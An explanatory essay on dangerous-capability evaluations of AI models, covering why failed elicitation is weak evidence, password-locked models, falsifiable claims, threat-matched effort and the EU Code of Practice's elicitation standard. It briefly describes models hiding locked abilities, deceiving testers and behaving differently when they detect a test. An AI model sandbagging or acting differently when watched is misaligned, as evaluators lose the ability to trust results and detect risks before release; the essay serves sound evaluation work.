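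An ability is hardest to test for when it exceeds what people can do, because nobody can write good demonstrations and testers may not recognise a good answer. For many dangerous tasks, testers also can't check an answer by carrying it out.

### What a failed search shows

One success at a task that is almost impossible to do by guessing, such as taking over a well-protected network, shows that a model can do it at least sometimes. Failures show only that the model didn't succeed under the test's conditions.

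If a tester repeats the same prompt 3,000 times and the model always fails, its chance of success with that prompt is probably below one in a thousand. But repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model would perform with a different prompt, a better scaffold or ten training examples. For example, a password-locked model might fail all 3,000 times without its password and succeed the first time with it.

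The preprint's claim of a "complete lack" would have to hold for every hazardous task and every reasonable way of getting a model to succeed at it, which is far more than tests on 22 apparently harmless tasks could show.

Sometimes we can easily tell without a test that a model lacks some knowledge or ability. For example, a model that finished training last year doesn't know a random 20-character password generated today. Most dangerous abilities can't be ruled out this simply, because the relevant knowledge is scattered through the training data and a model may be able to combine it.

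Failing to find an ability can still be strong evidence that the model lacks it if the search was good. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability. If the tester's methods would find it 90% of the time when it is there, a failed search lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 17%.

Testers can use password-locked models to estimate how reliably a search finds latent abilities. A colleague could give them several models, some with a locked ability, and ask them to identify which ones have it. A failed search of an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it lacks an ability if the testers had missed most of the locked abilities, and stronger evidence if they had found nearly all of them. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than the success rate suggests, because natural abilities may be harder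 to find than planted ones.

### Claims that somebody could refute

The opposite danger is using "latent" as an excuse to reject every negative result. However many tests a model fails, a worried person can say that nobody has found the right prompt yet. No experiment could refute that claim, and it could be made about any system, even one as simple as a pocket calculator.

Both sides can solve this by making limited claims. A safety team might report, for example, that four specialists with access to the weights spent three weeks on a model, trained it on 500 demonstrations, built a scaffold for it and made 3,000 attempts at each of 20 tasks without a success. If another team succeeded with the same resources, that would refute the claim that this level of effort doesn't elicit the ability. Someone who believes the ability is there should likewise say what would bring it out and roughly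 what resources that would take.

How hard testers search should depend on the threat. If a model is available only through a company's website, it may be most relevant to test what a determined user could achieve with prompts. If anyone can download its weights, testers should also try steering and further training, since other people can. A failed search by three people over a weekend is weak evidence of what a well-funded criminal group could do in a year.

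The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for the most serious risks. They use methods such as prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the chance that it deceives its testers. Under the code, testers should at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage and the tools that people are likely to use with the model.

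This standard is demanding but achievable, because it requires a stated level of effort rather than proof that an ability is absent. But it depends on someone correctly judging what misusers can do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. More attempts won't solve that problem if the model behaves differently in all of them from how it would in real use.

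A negative result also needs a date, because a fair report of what a model can't do may be wrong a month later, even if the model's weights haven't changed. For example, OpenAI roughly tripled an existing model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the harness.
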